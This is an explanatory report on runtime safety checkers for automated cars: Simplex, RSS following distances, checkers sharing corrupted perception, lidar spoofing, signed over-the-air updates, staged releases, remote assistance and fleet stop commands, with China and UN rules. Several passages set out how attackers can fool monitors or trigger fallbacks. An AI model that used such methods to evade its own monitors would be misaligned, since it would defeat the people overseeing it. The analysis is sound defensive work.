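The best-known arrangement is Simplex, which lets a car use a complex controller that nobody has proved safe. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but it is easy to check whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is always right, provided the fast program cannot add or delete items.

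A car usually cannot determine whether a command is correct in this sense. Sha's solution is to check whether a simpler, trusted controller could still keep the car safe afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which it can do so recoverable. The procedure is as follows:

1. The complex controller, such as a learned driving model, proposes a command.
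2. A monitor predicts where the car would be, and how fast it would be moving, after carrying out the command.
3. The monitor tests whether the trusted controller could keep the car safe from that state onwards. In a version that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out, it does this by simulating the trusted controller's next moves.
4. If the test succeeds, the command goes to the actuators. If it fails, the trusted controller takes over.
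5. Once the car is safe and stable, the monitor returns control to the complex controller.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 85 metres away. Its trusted controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs 25² / (2 × 4) = 78.1 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, the learned model outputs a command to hold the car's speed, which would bring it 2.5 metres closer to the lorry. The monitor allows the first two commands, which leave 82.5 and 80 metres, because the trusted controller could still stop the car within either distance. It blocks the third command, which is identical to the first two, because only 77.5 metres would remain. The trusted controller takes over at 80 metres, when the lorry is still more than three seconds away at the car's current speed, and stops the car 1.9 metres short of it.

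*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and regards the switching rule as the hardest part to design. The trusted controller must take over while it can still recover, but not so early that the complex controller's abilities are wasted. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows control to return to the complex controller only when the car is both safe and stable. If control returned as soon as the car was barely recoverable, the complex controller could repeat its mistake and the two controllers would alternate. A common remedy is two thresholds, for example taking over when the spare distance falls below 2.5 metres and returning control only when it exceeds 10 metres.

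The trusted controller also needs protection from the complex, learned one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs both on one chip but separates them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer's processors and memory between systems. The learned controller ran on one side under an ordinary operating system, while the monitor, the trusted controller and the links to the sensors and actuators ran on the other. In tests on a pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures that the learned controller would have caused. An intruder on the learned side would have to break through the hypervisor to reach the trusted controller, but a failure of the chip or its power supply would still stop both.

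Aircraft have used a similar arrangement for decades. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. This is harder in a road car, because whether the car can recover depends on other vehicles only metres away.

### Refusing, replacing and editing commands

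A checker that only vetoes is simpler than Simplex because it contains no second controller. Openpilot's interface unit works this way.

| Design | Response to an unsafe command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Veto only | Blocks it | The car needs a driver or another component to take over |
| Simplex | Gives control to a trusted controller | The change can be abrupt, and the trusted controller can do less |
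| Editing | Changes the command or its timing | Sometimes no safe edit exists |

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a checker editing commands. A car travelling at 10 metres per second is 95 metres behind one travelling at 13.9, and a faulty cruise control repeatedly sends commands to accelerate. The checker has to keep the cars more than 10 metres apart. It delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres, and allows the next two. When the gap falls below 100 metres again, it inserts a command to hold the speed. It later suppresses another acceleration and inserts a command to slow down. The car still follows the cruise control whenever that is safe, so the passenger might not notice anything.

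A checker that edits commands still needs a fallback. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested one such checker on a learned cruise control in simulation. The checker used its emergency action in 1,224 of 90,000 steps, or 1.4%. In 812 of those steps, no permitted command satisfied all the safety conditions, and in the other 412, the program that calculates the edit failed. None of these steps involved a collision. Although they were rare, they occurred in 140 of the 180 simulated trips.

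All three designs can detect only the kinds of fault they check for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty high-level commands that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up the trip's fuel budget. Checkers that considered only driving safety, including a Simplex design, detected none of these faults in 108 trips each. A checker that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. Another monitor, which reacted only after the car had broken a rule of the trip, detected faults in 41% of trips but left the success rate at 44% because it often intervened too late. These results support checking a car's route as well as its surroundings, although the predictive checker still missed many faults.

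### A minimum following distance

To decide whether a state is recoverable, a checker needs an exact definition of a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot prevent the others from hitting it.

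For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car in front. The response time *t* is how long the car behind takes to start braking, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. Afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front.

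Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8.

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁*t* | Distance at the original speed before braking | 12.5 m |
| ½*at*² | Extra distance if the car is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (*v*₁ + *at*)² / (2*b*) | Distance needed to brake from 26 m/s | 84.5 m |
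| *v*₂² / (2*B*) | Distance the car in front covers while stopping | −39.1 m |
| *d* | Minimum gap | 58.2 m |

The gap of about 58 metres is a headway of 2.3 seconds. If the gap becomes shorter, the car behind must brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which does this never hits the one in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than *B*.

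The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the response time to 1 second raises the minimum gap to 78 metres, while assuming the car behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4 reduces it to 30. Assuming the car in front could stop instantly gives 97 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. The cruise-control standard allows a 20-metre gap at this speed, which is safe by the formula only if the car behind can be relied on to brake at 7.3 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine how safe a car is and how much it holds up traffic.

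*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. The proof does not cover whether a car measures those distances correctly. If the rules require a gap of 58 metres and a faulty sensor reports a 50-metre gap as 60, the check passes even though the car is 8 metres too close. If the car in front then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car behind responds exactly as the rules require but still hits it at about 29 km/h.

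### When a checker uses the same faulty data

Chen and colleagues tested this problem on openpilot. In a simulator, a car travelling at 50 mph approached slower traffic while the researchers falsified the output of its perception software. One fault made the car ahead appear 10 to 38 metres further away than it was. Another altered the curve the car was meant to follow, and the mixed condition combined both. Each fault had 120 runs, and every run without protection ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents each protection prevented.

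| Protection | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Emergency braking alone, corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking alone, independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking, corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
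| Driver, command limits and emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

When the distance data was false, the same emergency brake prevented every accident if it used its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth if it used the corrupted data. Its braking rule was correct in both cases, but the corrupted data gave it the wrong distance. A second checker using the same data would have added little protection.

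The perfect score is also partly due to a brake that acted very early. It applied 90% of its force once the time to collision, in seconds, fell below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. For a car doing 50 mph behind one doing 30, that is 5.9 seconds, when the gap is still 53 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would use up only 8 metres of that gap before the speeds matched. A real car with this setting would probably brake hard in many harmless situations.

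An independent sensor made almost no difference to the number of accidents caused by steering faults, because an emergency brake measures the distance ahead, not the car's position in its lane. The brake prevented some of these accidents by chance, when the car was also accelerating towards the one in front and the brake stopped it before it left the lane. The best combination of safeguards still failed to prevent almost half of the steering accidents. To prevent the rest, a checker would need its own measurement of the lane and would have to act faster than the simulated driver, who took 2.5 seconds.

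### Which component has the final say

Adding protections did not always help. With both faults active, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented only 50% to 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the emergency brake's ability to override the driver. Most of the remaining accidents involved leaving the lane, which requires steering to correct. Hard braking can make steering less effective because both use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in total, braking at 7 m/s² leaves √(8² − 7²) ≈ 3.9 m/s² for steering.

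However, priority cannot be the whole explanation. The runs with emergency braking also had command limits. The driver and command limits without emergency braking prevented just 38.33%, and adding the brake improved that result. Separating the two effects would require runs with the driver and the emergency brake but no command limits.

A checker can also fail if its corrections have too little priority. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026) introduces *AutoAgent0*, a system that supervises a learned driving model, and compares it with simpler checkers in simulation. One of these used RSS to request braking, but its correction replaced the original plan only if the correction scored higher on a measure that combined collision risk, progress and lane keeping. When animals crossed the road, the checker detected the danger and requested braking, but the original plan scored higher and the car kept going. It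 braked later and still had a collision. Over 160 routes, adding this checker reduced the share of routes completed successfully from 63.8% to 55.6%.

A correction needed for safety should therefore not have to compete with the plan it corrects. Giving the checker a firm veto also has a drawback. In a separate test in *AUTOAGENTO*, a rule-based check that refused unsafe plans cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of successful routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often had no alternative except to brake. Better detection of road users and a planner for recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving round an obstacle, raised success to 83.4%. However, adding the planner raised collisions from 0.050 per route with better detection alone to 0.145, as cars that would have waited tried to get past.

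RSS is designed to avoid conflicts between the limits that different nearby cars impose. Each car sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the checker applies the lowest. If one car ahead requires acceleration of no more than 1 metre per second squared and another requires braking at 4 or harder, braking at 4 satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left out any duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. Such a duty could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front, and the checker would then need to rank the two. Designers still need a ranking when a checker can steer as well as brake, or when the driver disagrees.

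### Missing cars, phantom cars and false alarms

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested two common safety functions, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, with false lidar data in a simulator. When the car ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision, compared with none when the data was correct. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Phantom obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, even though most of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

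The researchers then changed the controllers but left the lidar software unchanged. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three frames in a row reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%, although a phantom obstacle that appears in all three frames still triggers the brakes. If the lidar produces ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame also delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 5 metres. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut the collisions caused by vanishing cars from 27.3% to 9.4%, but made trips 6.8% longer.

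A driving system can reduce false alarms without waiting by comparing several sensors. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each report a nonexistent obstacle in 0.1% of clear situations and miss a real one in 1% of cases, independently of one another.

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears on | False alarms | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sensor | 0.1% | 1% |
| Any of the three | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
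| At least two of the three | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| All three | Practically none | 3% |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree is a good compromise because it improves both figures. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray hides the obstacle from all three in 0.1% of cases, the miss rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%, and this shared failure causes most of the misses.

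Deliberate corruption is harder to handle than random error because an attacker can choose the false reading. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proved that if an attacker may control any *q* measurements, a Simplex monitor in a mobile-phone network can guarantee safety only if it could still tell safe states from unsafe ones after losing any 2*q* measurements. The proof that this condition is also sufficient assumes measurements without noise.

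The same reasoning applies to a car with two distance sensors, one of which may be under an attacker's control. If they report gaps of 40 and 90 metres, the readings alone cannot show which is false, so the car has to brake, perhaps needlessly, or risk a collision. A third sensor reporting 40 would show that 90 is false, because only one of the three can be corrupted. To withstand two corrupted sensors, the car would need five. A single sensor that the attacker cannot influence would be enough on its own. In Al-Eryani's example network, protecting three measurements raised the number of corrupted ones that the monitor could withstand from two to six.

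Authentication does not solve the problem, because a genuine device can accurately report a situation that the attacker has created, as the camera did in the JackZebra experiments. A monitor can keep the car safe by preparing for every situation that fits its measurements, but an attacker who brings the car close to the limit can then trigger the fallback at will and, if the fallback is to stop, choose where the car stops.

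### Checking a learned driving model

Testing alone cannot prove that a learned model is safe enough to drive without a checker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million hours, and propose one in a billion as a target for automated cars. A billion hours at 30 mph is 30 billion miles. A system that averaged one fatal accident per billion hours would still have about a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Developers would also have to repeat the testing after each change to the planning software.

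A checker avoids this by examining each path instead of the model that produced it. But the checker has to compare the path with the real road, so it needs perception too. If it uses the learned model's list of objects, it inherits the model's mistakes, such as the missing rider in the BadDreamer experiments.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two separate perception paths. Several learned models vote in the main path, and the fallback path uses simpler algorithms without machine learning. These are easier to verify but may recognise less. A lidar program that detects any solid object in the lane can stop the car for a fallen tree without identifying it, but cannot interpret a traffic light or an officer's gesture.

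Differences between the two paths also cause false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that a design with one safety perception system is sensitive to its false detections, since each one can trigger a switch to the fallback. Sending those detections to the normal planner as well largely solves this, because the planner then avoids the same phantom objects and its path passes the check. However, the two perception systems may then become intertwined during development and start to share errors.

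Another approach is to correct the learned perception while the car is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the simulated cars completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect information, but only 9 with a learned perception module. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the module's errors fell outside the range the researchers had derived from data, so the mathematical guarantee did not apply. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as an open problem for the whole field, because researchers can prove that a checker works if its picture of the road is good enough, but have no systematic way to combine that proof with the uncertainty of learned perception.

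### How deployed systems combine the two

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away but may ask them to take over. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how the system's main channel plans a comfortable path using combined data from all the sensors. At the same time, the car must meet separate safety conditions, each based on a single sensor channel. If it violates two or more of them, it switches to a safe fallback path. One faulty sensor alone therefore cannot cause an emergency stop.

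Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts a large learned model, the Waymo Foundation Model, at the centre of the company's system. In a later post, Waymo (2026) claims that an independent AI-based safety system on board monitors every path the driving software proposes. The company considers this essential at Level 4 because engineers find it hard to understand how a pure end-to-end model reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, similarly argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake.

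Waymo is describing its own product and has a commercial interest in contrasting it with competitors' end-to-end systems. An AI-based checker also differs from the trusted controller in Simplex, which is simple enough for engineers to verify. The AI checker may recognise more than a simple one, but if its developers trained it on the same data as the driving model, both could fail in the same situation. Waymo made its claim in August 2026, before that autumn's closed-lane incidents. If the safety layer was running in the cars involved, it did not keep them out of the closed lanes.

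According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company gave up its modular software because human values were very difficult to write into code. The British company Wayve trains one model for the entire driving task. In Tesla's supervised cars, an attentive driver uses their own eyes and judgement to check the system independently, a safeguard the Cybercab lacks.

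### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

When a checker rejects the driving system's commands, the car can stop in its lane, pull over or keep driving with reduced function. Each option needs different parts of the car to still work.

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and steering in a bend | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and behind, and somewhere to stop | A collision while changing lanes |
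| Drive on with reduced function | Enough perception for a lower speed | A second fault, or one that is worse than the car has detected |

Stopping in lane requires the least of a fallback system. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second stops in just over six seconds. It could briefly do so without cameras. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a design that relies on motion sensors alone when vision fails. On a straight road, a car whose heading is wrong by half a degree drifts about 0.7 metres sideways over the 78 metres it needs to stop, and just stays within its lane. At one degree, it would drift 1.4 metres and cross the line. The stopped car is then an obstacle, like the robotaxis on Wuhan's ring road.

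Pulling over removes that obstacle but takes longer, and a car with a faulty side sensor may be unable to change lanes safely. In a tunnel or on a bridge, there may be nowhere to pull over. While everything works, the car can continuously plan a fallback path, so that a trusted controller only has to follow the latest one. That path becomes outdated within seconds as other vehicles move, so the controller still needs some way to avoid a collision.

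Continuing to drive with reduced function makes sense when a fault leaves part of the car's perception working. Suppose a car loses its long-range sensor and can see only 50 metres. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 18 metres per second (65 km/h). At that speed, it would reach an exit 1.5 kilometres away in 83 seconds. A remaining sensor that fails once in 1,000 hours has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of failing on the way. That risk is far smaller than a stopped car's chance of being hit, if that chance is anywhere near the hypothetical 3% used earlier.

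The comparison changes if the car cannot identify the fault. A corrupted driving model or an intruder can keep causing unsafe commands for all 83 seconds, and the failure rate of a healthy sensor does not measure that risk. The car should then continue only if a controller that the fault cannot affect can drive it to the exit. Otherwise it should stop.

A car with only two modes, normal driving and an emergency response, tends to be too cautious at motorway speeds, according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. Some designs instead widen their safety margin gradually as perception becomes less certain. This works only if the car estimates its uncertainty well, because an overconfident estimate leaves the margin too small.

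Other designs have several fallbacks. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) places two RSS-based controllers behind the main one. The first still tries to reach a goal, such as a place at the roadside. If it can no longer do this safely, the second takes over and tries only to avoid a collision. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a set of fallback manoeuvres in parallel and uses one that remains feasible, while changing the original command as little as possible. It ran in real time on a small wheeled robot and a drone, but it still has no systematic way to build a set that covers enough situations.

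A fallback can also fail together with the checker that activates it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles, warns that one fault in the sensors, the model or the timing can invalidate both. If the checker misses a cyclist because of a camera fault, a fallback that uses the same camera may pull over into the cyclist's path. The survey also stresses that reaching a safe state does not complete the task. Before a stopped car moves off, it must confirm that the original fault is gone and the road around it is clear. If it cannot, someone has to collect the passengers and move the car.

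## Limits on software updates and remote control

A single over-the-air update can replace a car's driving system, its checker and its fallback. Remote staff may also be able to redirect or stop the car. Carmakers and robotaxi operators therefore need to limit what people and computers outside the vehicle can do to it.

### How an update reaches a car

The developer builds and tests the new software, then digitally signs it with a secret private key. The car checks the signature with a linked public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An intruder who copies the public key from a car therefore can't use it to sign software.

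The company puts the signed file on a server, and the car downloads it. One of the car's more powerful control units checks the signature and passes the software to the units that need it, usually while the car is parked. The car then restarts, checks that every unit starts and responds, and reports the result.

If the check fails, the car can roll back to the previous software version, provided it has kept a copy. But an attacker may want the car to return to an old version, because old versions often have known flaws. The car can prevent this and still recover from a failed check by rolling back only to the version it ran immediately before.

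### What one stolen key allows

If a company signs all its updates with one key, a thief with that key and access to the update server can install any software on every car. Uptane, a public standard for vehicle updates, divides signing authority among several keys so that, according to the standard, the theft of one does not necessarily endanger the whole system.

The design uses two servers, called repositories. The image repository lists all the software the company has released, and the director repository selects the software each car should install from that list. The director has to respond to individual cars at any hour, so its keys are normally on a connected computer. The company needs the keys for approving new software only at release time, so it can keep them offline.

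Each repository has four signing roles. The targets role signs each file's size and digital fingerprint. The snapshot role signs a record of which files the company released together, and the timestamp role signs a statement of whether anything is new. The root role specifies which keys are valid for the other three roles, so the company can withdraw a stolen key.

Suppose the director assigns new software to a car's brake unit. The car first gets the current time so that it can reject expired statements. It checks all four signatures from the director and all four from the image repository. It then compares the two descriptions of the file and installs the file only if the descriptions match.

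| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do | What still prevents worse |
|---|---|---|
| One timestamp key | Hide a new update, if they also control the server or connection | The key cannot approve software |
| All the director's connected keys | Withhold updates, or assign genuine software that does not work together | The attacker's own software is not in the image repository |
| The image repository's targets key | Approve malicious software | The other roles have not published it, and the director has not assigned it to any car |
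| The director's keys and the image repository's targets, snapshot and timestamp keys | Install malicious software | Nothing in the signature checks |

Some small control units cannot carry out the full check. Uptane lets them check only the director's targets signature and rely on a more powerful unit for the rest. An attacker who has the key for that signature and controls the more powerful unit could install their own software on the small one.

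A company can also require several keys for one role, as Uptane's deployment guide describes. If a role needs two of three keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least two are stolen that year is about 0.03%. Keeping all three in the same safe would remove most of that benefit. If different people hold the keys, two of them must approve each file, because the car rejects a file with only one signature.

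Some control units use secret keys that the company must also store. Uptane recommends keeping these keys on a separate, isolated server that performs only two operations for the director: checking a unit's report of its software version and encrypting software for that unit. An intruder who broke into the director could then misuse those two operations but could not copy the keys.

None of these signatures reveals a defect or a backdoor that was already in the software when the company signed it.

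### Releasing an update to 1% of cars first

A staged release limits how many cars receive a defect before anyone notices it. Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, and a new version cuts drive power on average once every 2,000 hours of driving. If every car receives it at once, about 50 lose power on the first day. If 1,000 cars receive it first, about one loses power every two days.

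The chance that the defect appears at least once in the first stage is 1 − e^(−*h*/*m*), where *h* is the total hours driven and *m* is the average hours between failures. The 1,000 cars together drive 6,000 hours in six days.

| Average time between failures | Chance of at least one failure in the first stage | Expected failures in six days if all cars had the update |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 95% | 300 |
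| 20,000 hours | 26% | 30 |
| 200,000 hours | 3% | 3 |

The first stage works well for the most frequent defect, limiting it to about three failures instead of 300, but would probably miss the other two defects. A second stage of 10,000 cars for another six days would have a 95% chance of revealing the defect that appears every 20,000 hours, but only a 26% chance for the rarest one.

The carmaker also has to recognise that the failure is new. If cars with the old software lose power once in 10,000 hours for other reasons, there is a 45% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 cars in six days, and about a 2% chance of three or more. The company should therefore compare the updated cars with a similar group on the old version. It should also choose the first 1,000 cars at random, because cars from one warm region won't reveal a fault that appears in frost.

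A health check in a parked car would probably have missed the fault in the Jeep Wrangler update, which could cut the power while the car was moving. Some faults also take longer to appear than a short trial lasts. The first known school-bus violation caused by Waymo's August 2025 software came 33 days after the software was released. A backdoor can pass every stage if the cars never encounter its trigger.

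Staging also delays security repairs. In the two-stage example, about 90% of the cars keep the old software for 12 days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it, the company may have to release the repair to all cars at once. Such a release should require more approvals than an ordinary one, because it skips the trial that would reveal a mistake.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance gives a driverless car information or suggestions, and the car still plans its own path. In remote driving, a person outside the car controls its steering and speed. In a February 2026 letter to US senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had not used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars can reject staff suggestions. Staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but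 had never done so in the company's US road operations.

Delay is a much greater problem for remote driving. Suppose the video and the command together take 0.3 seconds to travel, and the remote driver takes 1.3 seconds to react. A car moving at 10 metres per second would cover 16 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 1.6 metres at 1 metre per second. A company that needs remote driving to clear a stopped car from the road could therefore limit the speed to walking pace and have the car itself enforce the limit. The car must also be able to stop safely by itself if the connection fails.

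Advice can cause a violation too. In Austin, a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus illegally. The car can reject advice, but this offers limited protection because it requests help when its software is uncertain. One remedy would be for the car to immediately follow advice to be more cautious, but to require evidence from its own sensors before following advice to relax a rule.

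Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven US companies and found that their remote assistance differed widely. None revealed how often staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when few cars need help. If every car needed help at once and each request took an agent one minute, the last passengers would wait about 43 minutes.

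Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote assistance staff overseas, some of them in the Philippines, a practice Senator Markey's office calls risky. The senator had warned that hostile actors who physically took over such a centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). If Waymo's description is accurate, an intruder there could give the cars false advice but could not steer them. False advice to many cars could still be dangerous, and there is no public data on how often the cars reject bad advice.

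SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (August 2026) gives industry guidance on training and assessing these staff. Better training reduces honest mistakes but doesn't limit what an intruder can do with an agent's account. The security specialist Beau Woods recommends removing functions that a car does not need in normal or emergency operation. A company that never drives its cars remotely could leave out the remote-driving function so that an intruder couldn't switch it on.

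Some regulators want to require remote control rather than limit it. Shanghai's consultation draft on testing automated cars would have required cars without a safety officer on board to support both remote assistance and remote control, and to accept emergency instructions from the traffic police. Remote control can help clear a blocked road, but each additional party that can command the car is another that an attacker could impersonate.

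### A stop command for the whole fleet

An operator that discovers a dangerous fault may want to stop all its cars at once. If 1,000 cars stop in their lanes, and each has a 3% chance of being hit (the hypothetical figure used earlier), there would be about 30 collisions. The operator could instead tell every car to drive to a safe parking place. If that takes 10 minutes on average, the fleet would drive a combined 1,000 × 10/60 ≈ 167 more hours with the fault.

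Stopping at once causes fewer collisions only if the fault causes more than 30/167 = 0.18 collisions per hour of driving, or one every 5.6 hours. A fault that makes cars swerve at random might exceed that rate, but one that occasionally leads them into closed lanes probably wouldn't. The comparison leaves out how severe the collisions are and whether the stopped cars block ambulances.

A stop command should have several levels, such as taking no new passengers, parking at the next suitable place and stopping immediately. The immediate stop is the most useful to an attacker, who could use it to block a city's streets.

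Operators could divide the fleet by region and give each region its own keys for sending stop commands. Someone who stole one region's keys could then stop only the cars in that region. This protection fails if one administrator account can use all the keys, and a single region may still contain enough cars to block important roads. Separate keys also slow the response to a real fault that affects every region.

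A rate limit of 50 stop commands a minute would spread a stop of 1,000 cars over 20 minutes and give staff time to notice a mistake. But an intruder who controls the server could remove the limit, and a car has no way to detect how many others have stopped. A separate server with its own key could enforce the limit. Alternatively, each car could wait a random time of up to 20 minutes before stopping. This delay would spread out the stops even if the intruder controlled every server, but it would delay a genuine emergency stop just as much.

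Requiring two people to approve an immediate stop protects against one stolen account or one mistaken click. It helps less if both people rely on the same false alarm. It also delays the stop. If the second person takes two minutes to respond, 1,000 faulty cars drive for a combined 33 hours in that time. One person's approval could be enough to stop the cars from taking new passengers, because doing that by mistake causes little harm.

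Cars also need a fallback that works without a connection, so that a server failure does not make them all stop immediately. A car that loses contact could use its own sensors and stored map to reach a parking place. However, an attacker could then block the connection to keep a faulty car from receiving a genuine stop command. To limit this risk, the operator could give each car a permission to drive that expires after 30 minutes unless the server renews it. A disconnected car would then start looking for a parking space within 30 minutes. In a long outage the whole fleet would still park, but it would do so gradually if the permissions expired at different times.

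### China's response to the Wuhan stoppage

Two weeks after more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, three Chinese ministries met to discuss road tests of automated cars. They told local authorities to assess themselves, correct problems and strengthen oversight, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). A reported pause in new permits is less certain because the reports rely on unnamed sources. Reuters said in a report carried by The Standard that it could not immediately verify the pause.

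According to those accounts, the pause prevented companies from adding driverless cars, starting new tests or expanding to new cities. It did not stop existing services elsewhere, and the robotaxi companies Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were operating normally. The Star reported that officials had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after protests in Wuhan about taxi drivers' jobs.

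China gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which again relies on unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The cause of the stoppage was not published, so outsiders could not judge whether the review had dealt with it.

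None of these accounts connects the end of the pause to a specific new technical requirement. But Shanghai's new rules for automated-car tests and demonstrations, in force since 30 October, address some of the same problems. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of several language models, summarises these rules but warns that it is not authoritative.

The Shanghai rules require an operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, down from two hours in the consultation draft. By default, each car needs its own remote safety officer, but with approval one officer may supervise up to three cars. If 100 cars stopped at once, at least 34 officers would therefore be on duty to respond remotely. Sending staff to every car within 15 minutes would be much harder, and the crews might have to travel through the traffic jam the cars had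 caused.

A draft revision of China's road traffic law would also let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an automated driving system that endangers road safety. If parliament passes it, the state will have a legal way to stop the system across a whole fleet. Such an order would still need a safe procedure for cars already on the road.

### What the current rules require

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks, respond to them and manage cyber security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks involving suppliers and the servers that communicate with the vehicle. Under UN Regulation 156, manufacturers must protect software updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses and inform the user about an update. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.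 This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly and then cuts the drive power on the road, and the regulation does not require a staged release.

In June 2026 the UN body for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. They require a safety management system, a documented argument that the driving system is safe, and monitoring after it enters service. There are two regulations because some countries approve vehicles under UN regulations, while others, including China and the United States, write global technical regulations into their own law. In November, the European Union, China, the United States and four other countries proposed work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

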